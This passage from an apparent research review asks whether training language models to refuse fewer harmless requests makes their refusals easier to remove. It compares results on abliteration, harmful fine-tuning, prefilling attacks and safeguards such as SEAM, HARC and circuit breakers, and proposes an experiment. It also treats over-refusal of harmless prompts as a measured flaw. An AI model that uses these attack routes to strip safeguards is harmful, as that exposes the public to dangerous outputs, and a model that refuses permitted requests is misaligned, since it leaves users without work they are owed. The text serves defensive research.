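3. A weaker tendency takes less tampering to remove.

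The developer could miss the change entirely, as a rough calculation shows. Let m be the log-odds that the model refuses a typical harmful request, and suppose that each step of an attack lowers m by s. The model becomes as likely to answer as to refuse after

m / s

steps. If over-refusal training lowers m from 16 to 8, harmful compliance rises from about one in nine million to one in 3,000. A test with 300 harmful prompts would probably show no compliance in either case, but the attack now takes half as many steps. Low harmful compliance before an attack is therefore very weak evidence of tamper resistance. The calculation assumes that s stays the same, though over-refusal training could change it too, in either direction.

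### Where the premises hold and where they fail

Some safeguards don't work through refusal. O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of the pretraining data, so their models could reveal little of it even when they didn't refuse. The safeguard in *Fool's Gold* (2026) makes a model produce misleading content after an attacker has removed its refusal. Training to reduce over-refusal would not obviously weaken either safeguard, unless the training answers restored the facts that had been filtered out. But most open-weight models have neither safeguard and rely on refusal. Kuo and colleagues conclude that simple attacks will keep working on models that contain dangerous knowledge but refuse to share it.

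Whether over-refusal training weakens refusal of harmful requests depends largely on the data. Training on Yoon's one-sided pairs removed most refusals of harmful requests, while training on POROver's two-sided pairs preserved nearly all of them. Even with POROver, the model could have moved much closer to complying with the prompts it refused most firmly without changing the refusal rate. Training on both harmful and harmless prompts also doesn't guarantee that a model stays as safe. When Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, placing refusals after the beginning of a harmful answer reduced over-refusal but made the models less safe.

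Some evidence suggests that the strength of refusal affects how easily an attacker can remove it. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), researchers trained models on refusals with either eight or 16 different openings and abliterated them at successive points in training. Abliteration lowered the refusal rate most when that rate first reached its maximum, and less as training continued. The largest drop was 55 points with eight openings and 37.5 with 16. Further training therefore seems to have made refusal harder to remove even after the rate had peaked. Training to reduce over-refusal might reverse some of this effect without changing the rate.

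Hossain and colleagues found less consistent benchmark results when they compared base models with versions that developers had trained further for chat. After malicious attacks, the chat version of Qwen3-4B had an average harm score of 0.76, and the base version 0.84. In the Llama 3 family, the chat versions usually ended up more harmful than the base versions. Refusal rates were similar, so the difference apparently arose because the chat versions gave better answers. A strong enough attack may therefore erase any advantage from the earlier refusal training.

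Removing refusal may also be so cheap already that lowering the price, say from $5 to $2.50, would hardly matter. In Kuo's tests on Llama-3.1 8B, the abliterated model gave harmful answers to 99 percent of requests when it had no safeguard, and to between 79 and 98 percent when it had safeguards meant to resist fine-tuning.

A weaker tendency to refuse could matter more when fine-tuning removes refusals by accident than when an attacker removes them on purpose. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on harmless data stops when the model does its job well, regardless of how often it still refuses. Whether the refusals survive may then depend on how firm they were at the start. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B with a safeguard called CRL, which is related to circuit breaking. Its average harm score after harmless fine-tuning was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the unprotected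 model, although malicious attacks brought both to 0.85. Two models can therefore be equally vulnerable to deliberate attacks but differ in how safe they are after harmless fine-tuning.

### Attacks on models that over-refuse less

No published study appears to have reduced a model's over-refusal, attacked its weights, and run the same attack on a version without the over-refusal training. *HARC* comes closest. Its method couples the harmfulness and refusal signals, and also reduced Llama-3.1 8B's over-refusal on XSTest. *HARC* then fine-tuned the protected model on harmful prompts and answers, measuring harmful compliance every 20 steps. The table compares the method with other safety training for the same model, using a harm score from 0 to 1 averaged over four kinds of jailbreak.

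| Safety training | Over-refusal, XSTest | Harm under jailbreaks | Harmful examples needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 10.9% | 0.43 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.9% | 0.16 | about 160 |
| HARC | 3.5% | 0.09 | about 160 |
| Circuit breakers | 11.3% | 0.12 | about 400 |
| RepBend | 87.8% | 0.08 | held, but refused nearly everything |

The HARC model and the supervised model learned from the same prompts and failed after about the same number of examples, even though the supervised model over-refused nearly seven times as often. This counts against a simple link in which less over-refusal always means less tamper resistance, but it does not settle the question. HARC made the model both safer against jailbreaks and less prone to over-refusal, so one change could have lowered resistance while the other raised it by a similar amount.

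HARC does not reliably reduce over-refusal, either. On a second test of harmless prompts, the same Llama model's refusals rose slightly, from 7.4 to 8.1 percent. In models with about 70 billion parameters, over-refusal on XSTest rose from 4.8 to 6.5 percent for Llama and from 0.4 to 3.5 percent for Qwen. Most of the difference in over-refusal between HARC and supervised fine-tuning in the smaller Llama model came from a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless prompts. With that penalty but without coupling the two signals, over-refusal fell to 6.5 percent.

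In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) reduced over-refusal in a model already safeguarded by SEAM, their method for making harmful fine-tuning damage the model. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, with and without SEAM, on 2,000 OR-Bench prompts, all harmless, with answers from GPT-5-mini. The table shows the share of XSTest prompts that each model refused before and after this training.

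| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Without SEAM | 24 → 14% | 100 → 90% |
| With SEAM | 16 → 8% | 100 → 98% |

The unprotected model lost 10 points of justified refusals, and the protected one lost only 2. A safeguard against harmful fine-tuning may therefore also limit the side effects of over-refusal training. But Wang and colleagues did not attack either model after the over-refusal training. SEAM depends on harmful and harmless training pulling the weights in opposite directions near the released model, and training on 2,000 examples may have moved the weights out of the region where this holds. The protected model could therefore have lost its resistance to harmful fine-tuning even though it kept its refusals.

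*FalseReject* (2025) reports results for several kinds of jailbreak after over-refusal training, and for prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. On 200 harmful prompts, these attacks succeeded about as often as before the training or slightly less often. This shows that over-refusal training need not make a model easier to trick. None of the attacks changed the weights, so the results don't show how much fine-tuning the model would withstand.

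### Safety training that raises over-refusal

There is more evidence on the reverse effect, in which making refusal more robust increases over-refusal. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) had Llama 3 8B answer 5,000 harmful prompts, framed as role-play, hypothetical questions and the like, 64 times each. They kept the 2,388 prompts that led to harmful answers in some attempts but not all. They then trained the model on either the hardest half of these or a random half, pairing each prompt with one of the model's own safe answers.

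In two more versions, they alternated the same harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless ones that also looked like jailbreaks. A control version had only ordinary harmless prompts. The table gives results on harmful and harmless test prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of such jailbreak-style prompts, and on plainly worded harmless prompts. The last column uses the first two to calculate the measure of discrimination from signal detection theory.

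| Training | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal, jailbreak-like | Over-refusal, plain | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 2.0 |
| Ordinary prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 1.6 |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.0 |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 1.1 |
| Hardest half + harmless | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 1.7 |
| Random half + harmless | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 1.9 |

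Over-refusal on a second set of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks rose from 20.2 percent to between 74 and 80 percent after training on harmful prompts alone. It rose much less in the control version, so most of the increase came from the harmful prompts rather than from fine-tuning in general.

Adding harmless prompts to the training data removed much of the over-refusal but raised harmful compliance by 3 to 5 points. The mixed versions are a better trade-off than training on harmful prompts alone, as Gupta and colleagues say, but they discriminate no better than the original model. Training on harmful prompts alone roughly halved d, and mixing brought it back to about where it started, so the net effect was a model that refuses more harmful and harmless prompts alike. In a smaller, three-billion-parameter model, d fell from 1.9 to 1.0 and recovered only to 1.4.

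An older paper, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), reports the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning the model to refuse harmful requests phrased in the past tense easily reduced the success rate of such requests to zero, but over-refusal rose with the share of refusals in the training data.

These experiments concern resistance to prompts. Kuo and colleagues studied safeguards against changes to the weights, and counted refusals of ordinary Alpaca instructions by checking responses for stock phrases.

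| Llama model | No safeguard | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.5% | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| 3 billion | 0.4% | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| 8 billion | 0.1% | 2.6% | 2.4% |

The percentages are small, but hardly any Alpaca instructions look harmful, so a model that refuses one in 40 of them would probably refuse a much larger share of XSTest questions. ART, Kuo's own safeguard against abliteration, raised refusals of Alpaca instructions from 0 to 11 percent in a small Gemma model. It raised them from 3 to 9 percent when added to SEAM, but lowered them from 13.5 to 5 percent when added to TAR.

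Hardening does not always increase over-refusal either. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 refused 16 percent of harmless XSTest prompts with SEAM and 24 percent without it. Llama 2's high initial rate may explain why this result differs from Kuo's. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), which introduced ReFAT, reports that protected models refused at most 0.1 percent of general knowledge questions. This is a lenient test because few such questions resemble harmful requests.

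Hardening often raises over-refusal, but this does not show that reducing over-refusal weakens tamper resistance. Training on more harmful prompts can make a model refuse both more firmly and more broadly. Narrowing the range of refused requests afterwards might not change how firmly the model refuses the rest, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Why easy correction and tamper resistance conflict

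How a model learns to refuse also affects how easily someone can change its refusals later. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with eight or nine billion parameters to refuse. They used three methods: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on examples that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, which learns from preference pairs, as DPO does, but needs no frozen copy of the model. Each table cell gives over-refusal on XSTest, then harmful compliance on WildJailbreak.

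| Model | Supervised | Supervised with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60% / 48% | 43% / 45% | 34% / 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36% / 44% | 1% / 39% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62% / 35% | 24% / 37% | 32% / 19% |

Plain supervised fine-tuning did worse than ORPO on both measures in every model. The comparison is inexact because ORPO used fewer prompts and needed a rejected answer for each.

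Nguyen and colleagues wanted refusal that did not depend on a few components, safety steering that did not reduce the model's general ability, and small, local edits that could correct mistakes. None of the methods achieved all three. In the Gemma model trained with ORPO, many components contributed about equally to refusal. Pushing the internal states of several layers away from refusal reduced over-refusal from 31.2 to 20.4 percent, with only a marginal rise in harmful compliance, but editing a single attention head did not work. In the supervised Gemma model, editing one head hardly changed harmful compliance, probably because the other heads compensated.

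In Llama, by contrast, one attention head had an unusually large effect on refusal after supervised fine-tuning, but editing it made the model repeat itself. Steering whole layers towards refusal reduced the score on a general knowledge test from 35.5 percent to zero. The models were not very capable to begin with, since 35.5 percent is only about 10 points above guessing, but at zero they had evidently stopped giving usable answers.

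Nguyen and colleagues call this a trilemma, which is a strong claim to base on nine trained models. Their measurements also vary between runs. When they ran the same Gemma model twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refused to answered. Easy correction and tamper resistance are still likely to conflict, because an edit has the same effect whoever makes it. Suppose the log-odds of refusal is a sum of contributions from different parts of the model. If one part contributes nearly everything, a developer can correct over-refusal by editing that part, and an attacker can remove refusal the same way. If 20 parts contribute equally, editing one changes the log-odds by only 5 percent, which is of little use to either of them.

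HARC shows the same conflict in training. It changes only a narrow part of the model's internal states, and the paper attributes the small loss of general ability and small increase in over-refusal to this. The paper says this also makes HARC easy to undo with harmful fine-tuning, because an attacker has to disturb only that narrow part.

Reducing over-refusal conflicts with tamper resistance when an edit shifts all refusals together. An edit that affected only mistaken refusals would help a developer without helping an attacker, so the two goals are compatible to the extent that mistaken and justified refusals are separate inside the model. The overlaps that Maskey and colleagues measured suggest that this separation is partial and varies between models.

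A developer can also avoid some of the conflict by correcting over-refusal first and hardening the model last. But the hardening may bring back some mistaken refusals, which people who download the model may then find difficult to correct. SEAM is a partial exception, since over-refusal training still worked on the protected model. SEAM resists training on harmful answers, and the OR-Bench data contained none. However, an attacker can also use harmless data, as Yoon and colleagues did, and nobody seems to have tried their preference pairs on a SEAM-protected model.

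### An experiment that would decide the matter

The experiment would make four versions of one model. One gets no further training, one gets ordinary harmless data, one gets one-sided over-refusal training, and one gets two-sided training. The version with ordinary data is necessary because any fine-tuning can change refusal, as Gupta's control shows. The researchers would then attack every version with harmful fine-tuning, harmless fine-tuning and abliteration, raising the budget in stages. They would measure each version's tamper resistance as the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds.

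The two over-refusal versions should answer the same number of new harmless prompts, so that differences between them don't come from the amount of training rather than its type. Before the attack, both should also comply with harmful requests nearly as often as the original model does. If one-sided training had already removed most refusals, as in Yoon's experiment, an attack would have little left to remove. In that case, the researchers could stop the one-sided training earlier, or report that no stopping point gave a useful reduction in over-refusal without visible damage.

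If both over-refusal versions could be broken with smaller budgets than the version trained on ordinary data, the worry would be justified, and tests before release would have missed the problem. If only the one-sided version were easier to break, developers could protect tamper resistance by including harmful prompts paired with refusals in the training data. If neither were easier to break, reducing over-refusal would leave tamper resistance intact, at least at that level of reduction. The researchers should also run the experiment on a hardened model, because every version of an ordinary model may break at the smallest budget, which would hide any difference between them.

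Each version needs several training runs. If harmful compliance varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, five runs per version give a standard error of about 3 points for the difference between two versions. With only one run per version, a moderate effect could not be distinguished from chance.

Part of this design already exists. *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (2026) sets out a controlled test of training meant to spread refusal across more directions. The test compares that training with plain fine-tuning and with distillation, repeats the ablation several times, and measures how much the protection increases refusals of harmless requests. But it does not compare different kinds of over-refusal training. An experiment that did would not be especially large. Testing four versions with three attacks at five budgets, five times each, would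 take 300 attack runs, while Hossain and colleagues ran about 7,500 for their main comparison.
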